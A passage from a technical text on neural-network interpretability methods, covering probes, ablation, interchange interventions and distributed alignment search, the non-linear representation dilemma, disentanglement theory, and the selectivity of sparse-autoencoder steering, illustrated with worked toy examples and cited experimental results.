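The case is different when labels are used to train the network itself. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) gave chosen concepts, such as the colour red, a fixed place in a model's latent space by labelling only 0.08% of the training examples. The researchers chose these factors, but the factors are part of the resulting network, whereas an AlignSAE slot belongs to an autoencoder added after GPT-2 was trained.

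Slots that identify relations perfectly may still give little control over the model's answers. Yang and colleagues also trained AlignSAE on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 slots for 20 relations. The correct slot was the most active at both steps every time. Yet swaps succeeded at most 7.86% of the time, compared with up to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on information spread over many tokens, which a change to one activation cannot redirect.

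## Checking whether the network uses the factor

AlignSAE's swaps belong to the second rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention, because they change a factor to test whether the network uses it. Such experiments support stronger claims than a probe does. But researchers often train the change to produce the output they want, and this training can create an effect that the network never produces on its own.

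### Ablation, steering and interchange

Suppose a probe has yielded a sentiment direction d = (1, 0). A favourable review gives the activation h = (3, 1), and an unfavourable one gives h′ = (−2, 4). A researcher can change the first activation in four ways and then let the later layers finish the computation:

| Intervention | New activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation deletes the part along d | h − (h·d)d | (0, 1) |
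| Steering adds a chosen amount of d, here −4 | h − 4d | (−1, 1) |
| Interchange copies the part along d from the other review | h + (h′·d − h·d)d | (−2, 1) |
| Whole-state patching copies everything | h′ | (−2, 4) |

Ablation may set the factor to a value that no real review produces. In steering, the researcher chooses how much of the factor to add, and should add it along the factor's writing direction, not the direction along which a probe reads it. An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the *base*, and takes the new value from a second input, the *source*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" while a researcher replaces part of its activation with the value from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model answers "Paris", the replaced part matters for recalling where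 a landmark is.

The network computed both values in an interchange, but it may never have produced them together. For example, (−2, 1) in the table combines values from two reviews. Whole-state patching avoids this problem by keeping each activation intact, and it needs no fitted direction. However, it can't isolate sentiment because it also copies everything else that differs between the reviews. It still provides a reference for interventions that try to isolate sentiment.

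### Deleting one direction does not test necessity

Researchers often delete a probe's direction and measure how much the network's performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the network needs the concept, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Yuhang Jiang, 2026) showed that the deletion usually doesn't remove the concept from the network.

Jiang trained small sequence models to track a running quantity, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. Jiang fitted a probe to read the quantity from the model's activations, deleted the direction the probe used, and fitted a new probe to the altered activations. In the first layer of a transformer, probe accuracy for nesting depth was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In Mamba, a recurrent model, probe accuracy for parity went from 0.987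 to 0.988.

Suppose the activation contains two copies of a value, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Setting that copy to zero gives (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network will fail at its task if its later layers read the first copy, but its output won't change if they read the second. Neither result shows what the network would do without y, because the activation still contains it.

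If deleting the factor's direction lowers performance much more than deleting random directions does, the later layers depend on that direction, as they must if the network uses the factor. This doesn't show that the network needs the information, or that no other factor carries it. We can conclude even less from a small drop in performance, because the later layers may have used another copy of the information.

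To test necessity, Jiang deleted a direction, fitted a new probe, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted from the 128-dimensional activations. Jiang then deleted all these directions at once in the running model and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy was lost. On parity and a task that tracks the order of three objects, deleting one direction had reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

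The exception was Mamba on parity, which lost 46% on average, though the result varied greatly between training runs. In one run, a new probe trained after deleting 23 directions reached only 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the model solved the task as well as before. Parity had been decodable at that layer, but the model didn't need it in linear form there.

The bracket task shows why the comparison with random directions matters. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 reduced performance by 31% to 64%, so part of the damage came from destroying most of the layer. The comparison was clearer for the transformer when only 32 directions were deleted. Its performance fell by 83% without the probes' directions and by 3.8% without random ones.

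Even this test may leave information about the factor behind. Many of the runs reached the limit while a probe could still beat chance, and a nonlinear decoder might recover what linear probes can't. The random subspaces are also a lenient control, because fitted directions often carry far more of the activations' variation. For single directions, Jiang used random directions with matched variation as the control and found that they caused almost no damage. For whole subspaces, an assessor could build the control from directions found by probes trained on shuffled labels.

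### What drives the probe and what drives the next word

A network may also use some features to compute a concept and others to choose its next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, studied this with *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct what a layer's computation adds to the activation. They traced which transcoder features contributed to a probe's score and, separately, which contributed to the model's next token. These two sets of features can plausibly differ when a prompt quotes a toxic message from a harassment report. The model may detect the toxicity but continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

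They then deleted features that appeared in only one of the two traces, or in both. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Features deleted | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

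Across the four concepts Palit and colleagues tested, deleting the features found only in the next token's trace changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost unchanged. They conclude that the network uses separate machinery to encode concepts and to generate text.

Some of this separation comes from how the features were selected. A feature enters the first group only if the trace found no important contribution to the next token, so deleting it would be unlikely to change that token. The features in both traces are more informative. For truthfulness, deleting them almost eliminated the probe's score and changed two thirds of the tokens, which suggests that the probe and the output depend heavily on the same features. The next token is also a narrow measure, because a model that has detected toxicity might show it only several words later. Still, the results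 show that deleting features can substantially lower a probe's score without changing the next token.

### Learning which part to exchange

An interchange is most informative when a researcher has a definite hypothesis about how the network computes its answer. For example, a task might have two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first computes L, which records whether the left pair matches, and then uses L and the right pair to work out the answer.

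Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so the answer is "yes", but the left pair doesn't match in the source input. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set L to its value from the source input, the answer becomes "no". If part of the network's activation encodes L, replacing that part with its value from the source input should also make the network answer "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

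The researcher still has to find the part that holds L. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it as follows:

1. Multiply the activation by an adjustable rotation matrix, and assume that the first k coordinates of the result hold L.
2. Run the base and source inputs, copy those k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Let the rest of the network produce an answer.
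4. Adjust the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and repeat with new pairs of inputs.

DAS is a stricter test than a probe because the network's own weights stay fixed and its later layers produce the answer. But DAS is also supervised by the answers that the hypothesis predicts, and training searches the activation space for any part that makes the later layers give those answers. High accuracy may mean that the search found L or that it found some other way to produce them. CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods by Arora and colleagues (2024), reports that DAS finds effects even in untrained models.

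### How an unrestricted map makes the test trivial

Rotation is a choice, since nothing in the definition of an interchange requires the map from activations to variables to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any invertible map at each layer, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that:

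- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- different inputs always give different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it;
- the network has enough layers and entries to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with an entry to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. In the example, if neither pair matches in the source input, the correct answer is "yes" for both the base and source inputs. The map gives the base activation the code (1, 1) and the source activation the code (2, 2). Either coordinate identifies the input, so it determines every fact about it, including L. We declare that the first coordinate holds L.

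Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives the code (2, 1). No input has this code, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The algorithm's answer after this exchange is "no", so we choose an activation that makes the network output "no". We can do the same for every other mixed code. There are always enough activations, because there are only countably many mixed codes but uncountably many activations that produce a given answer. The exchange then succeeds every time, even if the network never compares the left pair, because we built the algorithm's answers into the map.

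This proof shows only that such a map exists, and training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps for the Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with one of the two names. The algorithm's only variable was the order in which the names appear. Although the theorem covers only networks that solve the task, the maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, even when fully trained.

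Keeping test sentences out of the training set did not expose the problem, because the training and test sentences used the same names. When the test sentences used different names, the map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, a nonlinear map still worked perfectly and a linear one worked fairly well.

### What a linear map assumes

A linear map prevents the lookup trick because it can't place mixed codes one at a time. If the columns of a matrix P are the k directions to exchange, the new activation must be

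h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. Once the researcher has chosen P, this formula fixes the result for every pair of inputs, including pairs that played no part in training. If the exchange still works on these, the later layers must respond to the chosen directions in a regular way.

The restriction leaves more freedom in large models than in small ones. A rotation of 16 coordinates has 120 adjustable numbers, whereas a rotation of the 1,024 coordinates in the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested has more than half a million. They note that interchange accuracy with a linear map sometimes exceeds the network's own accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

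More importantly, the restriction assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, a linear search can miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks store sequences nonlinearly. In their own experiments with the matching pairs, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. Nonlinear maps did almost perfectly at all three layers, so whether the variable appeared to be present at the third layer depended on the map.

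The *non-linear representation dilemma* is that a linear map may miss a factor, while a sufficiently flexible map can find any factor, and no established principle determines how flexible the map should be. The dispute over how powerful a probe should be involves the same trade-off and is also unsettled.

Comparing maps across training partly solves this problem. The largest Pythia model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy from the start, so its success isn't evidence that training produced anything. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this pattern into a formal argument for linear representations. But the pattern fits the definition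 of a revealed factor, because whether the simple maps succeed depends on what the network learned.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even a perfect score with a simple map does not necessarily identify a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute the XOR of two inputs. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for them to check every set of units.

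Two algorithms for computing XOR matched the network perfectly under interchange, even though their intermediate variables differ. One computes "at least one input is true" and "not both inputs are true", then requires both. The other computes "only the first input is true" and "only the second input is true", then accepts either. Altogether, 159 ways of assigning the variables to units had an accuracy of 100%. A separate search found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own.

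Tasks with more inputs and outputs may rule out more alternatives, so these counts don't carry over directly to language models. But the experiment shows that a common inference is invalid. If exchanging a proposed sentiment factor works every time, that supports the claim that the factor fits the network's behaviour. To conclude that the network computes sentiment this way, we also need to show that rival factors fail. Méloux and colleagues allow that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

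### The dispute over dormant pathways

A linear map with a single direction can also mislead. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the base and source activations differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output depends only on the second coordinate, so its sensitivity to the activation is w = (0, 1). Copying the whole source activation doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate is the same in both activations. But Δ has a component of 1/√2 along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2, so exchanging only that component moves the activation by (1/2, 1/2) and raises the output by 1/2.

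Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *disconnected* because it differs between the inputs but has no influence on the output, and the second *dormant* because it could influence the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. The diagonal combines the two, so an exchange along it uses the difference in the disconnected coordinate to change the dormant one, which changes the output. A researcher would conclude that the direction carries the concept, although neither coordinate both differs between the inputs and influences the output.

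They expect this to be common in the feed-forward blocks of transformers. The hidden layer of such a block typically has four times as many entries as its output, so the next matrix must map at least three quarters of the hidden layer's directions to zero, which makes them disconnected. On the name-completion task, they trained a direction in a block that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. Exchanging that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while exchanging the block's whole activation increased it by 8%.

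In the two-dimensional example, exchanging the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, lowers the output by 1/2, so one could also interpret the same figures as evidence that the activation contains two real pathways whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible in general, because nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a network would have to contain such a perfectly balanced pair.

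Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote them as saying that substantiated cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

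Both sides can accept that the intervention changes the output, but they disagree about what the change is evidence for. The successful exchange supports the claim that the network could respond to a signal along this direction, which may matter to someone who wants to steer the model. But Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about whether the network uses the direction to process ordinary reviews, because copying everything that differs between two reviews leaves the output almost unchanged.

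### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz extend this comparison to cases where whole-state patching does have an effect. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and completes "This movie is". They measure how much the log-odds of "terrible" over "great" change when a negative review replaces this one. At the last state, from which the model computes its next word, whole-state patching must produce exactly the same change, since the input can affect the output only through this state. Patching a single direction that DAS learned there produced 2.98 times that change.

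The explanation is a short calculation. For small changes, the output changes by w·v when the activation changes by v. Exchanging the part along a direction d changes the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ).

If d₁, d₂, … are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, then

e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … ≈ w·Δ,

which is the effect of whole-state patching. The parts sum to the whole, so one part can exceed it only if the others together push the output back.

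For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does exchanging only the part along Δ. Exchanging the part along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and exchanging the part perpendicular to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction matches the difference between the inputs less well than Δ does, but it has a larger effect because exchanging the part along it moves the activation 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ.

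If all pairs of inputs share one direction w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in activation. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the last state was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of what changes between two inputs is therefore nearly perpendicular to what the output reads, and this leaves a lot of room for a learned direction to exceed the whole.

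Whether DAS learns a direction whose effect exceeds T depends on its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, still rewards a higher probability for the desired word after the effect has passed T. Across fourteen models, it produced an effect above T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some single direction could exceed T. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS from the same starting directions with a squared-error objective that penalised any departure from T, and the effects were typically within about 3% of T. The network and inputs were the same, so the objective accounts for most of the excess.

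Testing on new inputs doesn't solve this problem. On the name task with new sentence templates, the learned direction still exceeded T in all 13 cases with two names. New names can show that a map has memorised its training inputs, but an exaggerated effect can carry over to new inputs. Accuracy can also hide the excess, because it can't exceed 100% however far the output moves.

### Reporting a learned effect

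Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Inside a network, a word's activation may matter only in combination with another's, so they measure it alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever effect is larger on the training pairs. Their check has three steps:

1. Measure this reference effect, with an interval for its uncertainty.
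2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference effect isn't clearly above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the learned exchange with *attention* frozen. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others, and freezing it shows whether the exchange works by redirecting it. For the film review, they report these effects as multiples of T:

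| Place | Learned effect | Reference effect | Ratio | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "cherished", the learned effect is much larger than the reference effect, and most of it disappears when attention is frozen. The learned direction therefore works mainly by making later tokens attend to the word more than they normally would, so its effect is not strong evidence that layer 10 stores the review's sentiment there. At the last state, the learned effect exceeds the reference effect because of the geometry just described, not because of attention.

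In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had a significant effect and whole-state patching did not, though most of these effects were small (median 0.04T).

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction represents sentiment. A direction that mixes sentiment and formality could also have a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues validated one direction by examining the mechanism around it, and its effect on the name task was still larger than that of the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). The reference can also miss effects that require three or more parts of a sentence to change together.

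### A procedure for testing use

An assessor who wants to know whether a network uses a proposed sentiment factor can proceed as follows:

1. **Site.** Choose the layer and token before seeing the test results, and make sure that the probe and the intervention act on the same vector. Jiang found that some software stores the final activation only after a normalisation step, so a researcher can easily probe one vector and change another. The layer with the best probe isn't necessarily the best site. In Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy was highest at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7.
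2. **Reference effect.** Exchange the whole activation between favourable and unfavourable reviews. If the output doesn't change, even when another part of the sentence changes too, there is no evidence that the network uses sentiment at this site, whatever a learned direction can do.
3. **Restricted map.** Exchange as few directions as possible with a linear map, and test it on films and phrasings that played no part in the fitting. Train it to match the reference effect instead of the largest effect. The difference between the average activations of the two classes is a useful comparison because nobody trains it on the output. Outside the name task, its effect was close to that of whole-state patching.
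4. **Random-network control.** Repeat the search with the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If the exchange works as well there, the map is too flexible or the test inputs are too similar to the training inputs.
5. **Refitted probe.** After any ablation, train a new probe on the altered activations. If it still finds sentiment, describe the result as dependence on one direction. To claim that the network needs sentiment at this site, keep deleting directions until new probes fail, and compare the damage with that from control subspaces of the same size.

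## Checking whether the factor carries other concepts

A network may use a sentiment factor that also carries another concept, as in the toy network whose first entry rose with formality. A probe for sentiment could still be perfectly accurate in that network, and swapping the entry between reviews would still change the output as expected. An assessor has to measure the second concept as well to find it.

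### Consistency and restrictiveness

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties. They consider a generator g that turns latent factors z into data, such as pictures of objects that vary in size, shape and colour. They assume a device that can perfectly measure the true factors in any picture. Suppose the latent z₁ is meant to control size, and call the other latents z₂.

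- *Consistency*: fix z₁ and draw z₂ twice. The two pictures must show the same size, so the average of (size(g(z₁, z₂)) − size(g(z₁, z₂′)))² is zero.
- *Restrictiveness*: fix z₂ and draw z₁ twice. The two pictures must agree on everything except size.

A latent disentangles size if it is both consistent and restrictive, and neither property implies the other. Among thousands of models that other researchers had trained, Shu and colleagues found one with a latent that was consistent but not restrictive, since it always determined an object's colour but also changed the object's type. In another model, a latent was restrictive because it changed only colour, but it was not consistent because the colour it produced depended on the other latents.

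### What labels for one concept leave open

Suppose the data come with labels for one true factor, s₁, and a generator learns to produce both data and labels, using its latent z₁ as the label. Shu and colleagues prove that if the generator's output has exactly the same distribution as the real data and labels, then z₁ is consistent with s₁.

The proof starts from the fact that the measuring device always agrees with the label on real data. Generated data and labels have the same distribution as real ones, so the device must also agree with z₁ on generated data. The measured factor therefore always equals z₁, whatever the other latents are. Weaker kinds of label also work, such as pairs known to share the factor, or pairs marked to show which example has more of it.

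None of these labels guarantees restrictiveness. Let s₁ be a reviewer's opinion and s₂ the formality of the writing, both uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. A model could use the latents

z₁ = s₁, z₂ = (s₁ + s₂) mod 1,

where "mod 1" drops the whole number, so that 1.3 becomes 0.3. The model generates a review by setting s₁ = z₁ and s₂ = (z₂ − z₁) mod 1.

The labels fit perfectly, because z₁ is the opinion. The latents are also independent. Whatever the opinion is, adding a uniform s₂ and dropping the whole number gives a value that is uniform between 0 and 1. For the same reason, the generated reviews have the same distribution as the real ones. But look at what happens when someone changes one latent at a time:

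| | z₁ | z₂ | Opinion s₁ | Formality s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change only z₂ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Change only z₁ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Changing z₂ does not affect the review's opinion, as consistency requires. But z₁ is not restrictive, because changing it makes the review much less formal as well as more favourable.

The modulo map has a jump where the sum passes 1. Shu and colleagues assume continuous generators, which rules out this jump unless 0 and 1 count as the same point, as they do for angles. Their own counterexample avoids the jump by using an angle as its first latent. The generator rotates a point inside a disc by that angle. Rotating a uniformly filled disc doesn't change its distribution, so the mixing again can't be detected from the data.

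In the modulo example, z₁ reads the opinion perfectly. The flaw is in z₂, which also contains the opinion and is held fixed when we change "only z₁". A probe likewise provides only z₁ and does not describe the rest of the activation, which is why knowing a factor's reading direction did not determine its writing direction.

### Which data would close the gap

Shu and colleagues give rules for combining guarantees about different factors:

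- A set of factors is restrictive exactly when all the remaining factors, taken together, are consistent.
- If two sets are consistent, so are their union and their overlap. The same holds for restrictiveness.
- If every single factor is consistent, every factor is disentangled. The same holds if every single factor is restrictive.

The first rule implies that labels for all the remaining factors would solve this problem. In the example, labels for formality would force z₂ to equal s₂.

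Pairs in which only the target changes would also work. For example, the two reviews in each pair might differ only in opinion. The model has to imitate these pairs by changing z₁ while holding z₂ fixed. If changing z₁ also changed formality, the model's pairs would not match the real ones, so training would not produce this solution.

Pairs that differ in more than one concept can also work. If opinion and formality change in one collection of pairs, and opinion and length change in another, then opinion is restrictive by the overlap rule. Shu and colleagues tested six combinations of this kind on Shapes3D, a dataset of coloured shapes. Five behaved as predicted, and the researchers attribute the sixth result to a training setting that kept the generator from matching the data.

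Two of the rules (union for restrictiveness and overlap for consistency) also require that any combination of factors can be turned into any other by changing one set of factors at a time, passing only through combinations that occur. A collection with only favourable formal reviews and unfavourable casual ones would fail this condition.

Nobody can list all the remaining factors in text. Shu and colleagues allow for this by adding a variable for everything unmeasured. Restrictiveness then means that changing the latent affects only its own concept and possibly unmeasured factors. A claim that a factor carries only sentiment should therefore name the other concepts the researcher checked.

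Shu and colleagues scored both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. The modulo example scores 1 for consistency and 0 for restrictiveness. They then scored 864 models trained on Shapes3D, each with data that targeted only one of the two properties. The two scores were strongly correlated, although the theory gives no reason for them to be related. Shu and colleagues attribute the correlation to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. They suspect that this bias misled other researchers into thinking that labels for one factor were enough to disentangle it.

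In practice, labelling one factor often produced both properties. But this happened because of how these image generators learn, so it may not happen with a probe or autoencoder fitted to a language model.

### Scoring several concepts at once

To test this, Mueller and colleagues fitted probes and several kinds of SAE to activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used the generated sentences, each labeled for voice (two values), tense (two), sentiment (three) and domain (four). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science.

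To study correlated labels, they oversampled positive sentences about science in the fitting data until the correlation between "positive" and "science" reached a chosen value from 0 to 1. All the concepts were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

Their first score was the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). For each concept value, such as "positive", they found the unit whose activity correlated most with the label in the fitting data. They then measured that unit's correlation with the label on the test sentences and averaged the results. For probes, they used the probe's output instead of a unit. An MCC of 1 means each concept has a unit that tracks it perfectly, up to scale.

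Probes scored much higher than SAEs at correlations up to 0.9, although the probes' scores began to fall above 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts, scored lower than probes, but their scores held steady even at a correlation of 1. A second experiment, which correlated the past tense with the passive voice, gave similar results.

To find out why the SAEs scored lower, Mueller and colleagues turned to DCI-ES, a set of scores of which they used four:

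| Score | High when |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement (D) | Each unit helps to predict only one concept |
| Completeness (C) | Each concept depends on only one unit |
| Informativeness (I) | A classifier can predict the concepts from the units |
| Explicitness (E) | A very simple classifier is enough |

The first two scores require a classifier that predicts the concepts from all the units, along with a measure of how much it relies on each unit. Let P_ij be the share of unit i's importance that goes to concept j. The unit's disentanglement is

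D_i = 1 + Σ P_ij log P_ij,

where the sum runs over the concepts and the base of the logarithm is their number. With four concepts, a unit that matters for only one scores 1. A unit that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to the shares of one concept's importance that go to different units.

The SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low completeness. Most units responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many units. A probe's performance generally levelled off once it could use about ten units. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a unit would have little effect on other concepts, but might also have too little effect on its own.

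### Steering one concept and moving the others

To test this expectation, Mueller and colleagues set the top unit for each concept value to five times its highest activity in the fitting data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how far the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their measure of steering selectivity is

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|.

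The target isn't part of the sum, so the score can exceed 1, and it has no upper limit. The table gives the average over units, with the best unit in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation when fitted | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
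| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the target concept, but it also moved unrelated ones. For a unit that scores 0.29, the changes in other concepts add up to about 3.4 times the change in the target. For positive sentiment, this sum covers eight values of voice, tense and domain, so each moves about 0.43 times as far as the target on average. These side effects are still much too large for anyone who wants to change sentiment alone.

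Correlated labels don't seem to be the main cause, because raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons. The probes used for measurement are also an unlikely cause, because each was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on unrelated ones.

Another possibility is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong units. They cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the units that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. They therefore repeated the experiment with units chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

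The disentanglement score may have overstated how well the factors were separated. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores on artificial codes with known flaws. One code mixed all the factors, yet its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of units per factor went from 1.5 to 10. An SAE with thousands of units and four labelled concepts has far more than 10 units per concept.

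MCC can also mislead when concepts are correlated or samples are small. If two concepts have a correlation of ρ, a unit that adds them together correlates with each at √((1 + ρ)/2). That is 0.71 when the concepts are uncorrelated and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, although the unit mixes them equally in both cases. In one test by Joshi and colleagues, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many units as examples. They recommend using many more examples than units and reporting the score of a random code for comparison. Mueller and colleagues avoided both problems by testing on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated and using separate data to choose each unit.

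Even an accurate disentanglement score would not have settled whether the factor carries other concepts, because the score describes what activates a unit, while the effect of steering depends on what the unit's decoder direction adds to the network's activations.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two units at once. In almost every case, the effect on a concept was the sum of the two separate effects. The separate effects predicted between 98% and 100% of the variance in the combined ones. They call such units *disjoint*, meaning that the units don't interact. Disjoint units need not be selective, as an invented example shows:

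| Unit steered | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +4 | +1 |
| Positive | +2 | +3 |
| Both | +6 | +4 |

The effects add up perfectly even though each unit changes both concepts. Additivity helps predict what a combination of interventions will do, but it doesn't show that two concepts have separate mechanisms. Mueller and colleagues fitted the sparse shift autoencoders to the final layer, where the measuring probes also were. Additivity is close to guaranteed there, because a linear probe's response to the sum of two directions is the sum of its responses to each.

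The experiment shows that steering can have side effects despite good scores on MCC and DCI-ES, even with simple sentences and exact labels. It covers only two small models, four concepts and sentences generated from a grammar, so it doesn't establish how often steering has side effects in general.

### Accurate probes that follow a correlated cue

A probe for a concept can be accurate by detecting something else that usually appears with it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed the extent of this problem in ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained a linear probe for each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that did not.

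For every concept, they then built a second probe that never saw the object:

1. Run the first probe on new pictures without a horse.
2. Collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these mistakes from other pictures without a horse.
4. Test both probes on pictures with and without real horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, was 0.44.

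Some of the overlap may be legitimate. A cow that activates a horse probe has four legs and a similar outline, which are reasonable evidence for a horse. The researchers also generated images that strongly activated the probes, and these suggest that scenery mattered. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because visible sky indicates an outdoor scene.

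Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the role of scenery more directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural and may disturb the network in other ways, so scenery may not account for the whole drop. However, the accuracy of probes trained to locate the object in the picture fell much less, from 63.3% to 59.0%. These probes were the least accurate in the comparison on the original pictures, but they were more accurate than the standard ones on pictures with random backgrounds.

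Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found the same weakness in probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service, and define N the same way for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe's output is at least 1 for reviews that praise the service and at most 0.5 for the others. Both probes therefore rank the reviews correctly by service and have a perfect AUROC, although only the first ignores the food.

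Klein measured the difference in real probes using pairs of texts in which an edit changed only the unwanted concept, or *nuisance*. Two language models checked the edits and discarded any that changed something else important. Klein then divided the shift in the probe's output by the gap between its average outputs for the two target classes. A ratio of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the output as far as changing the target would.

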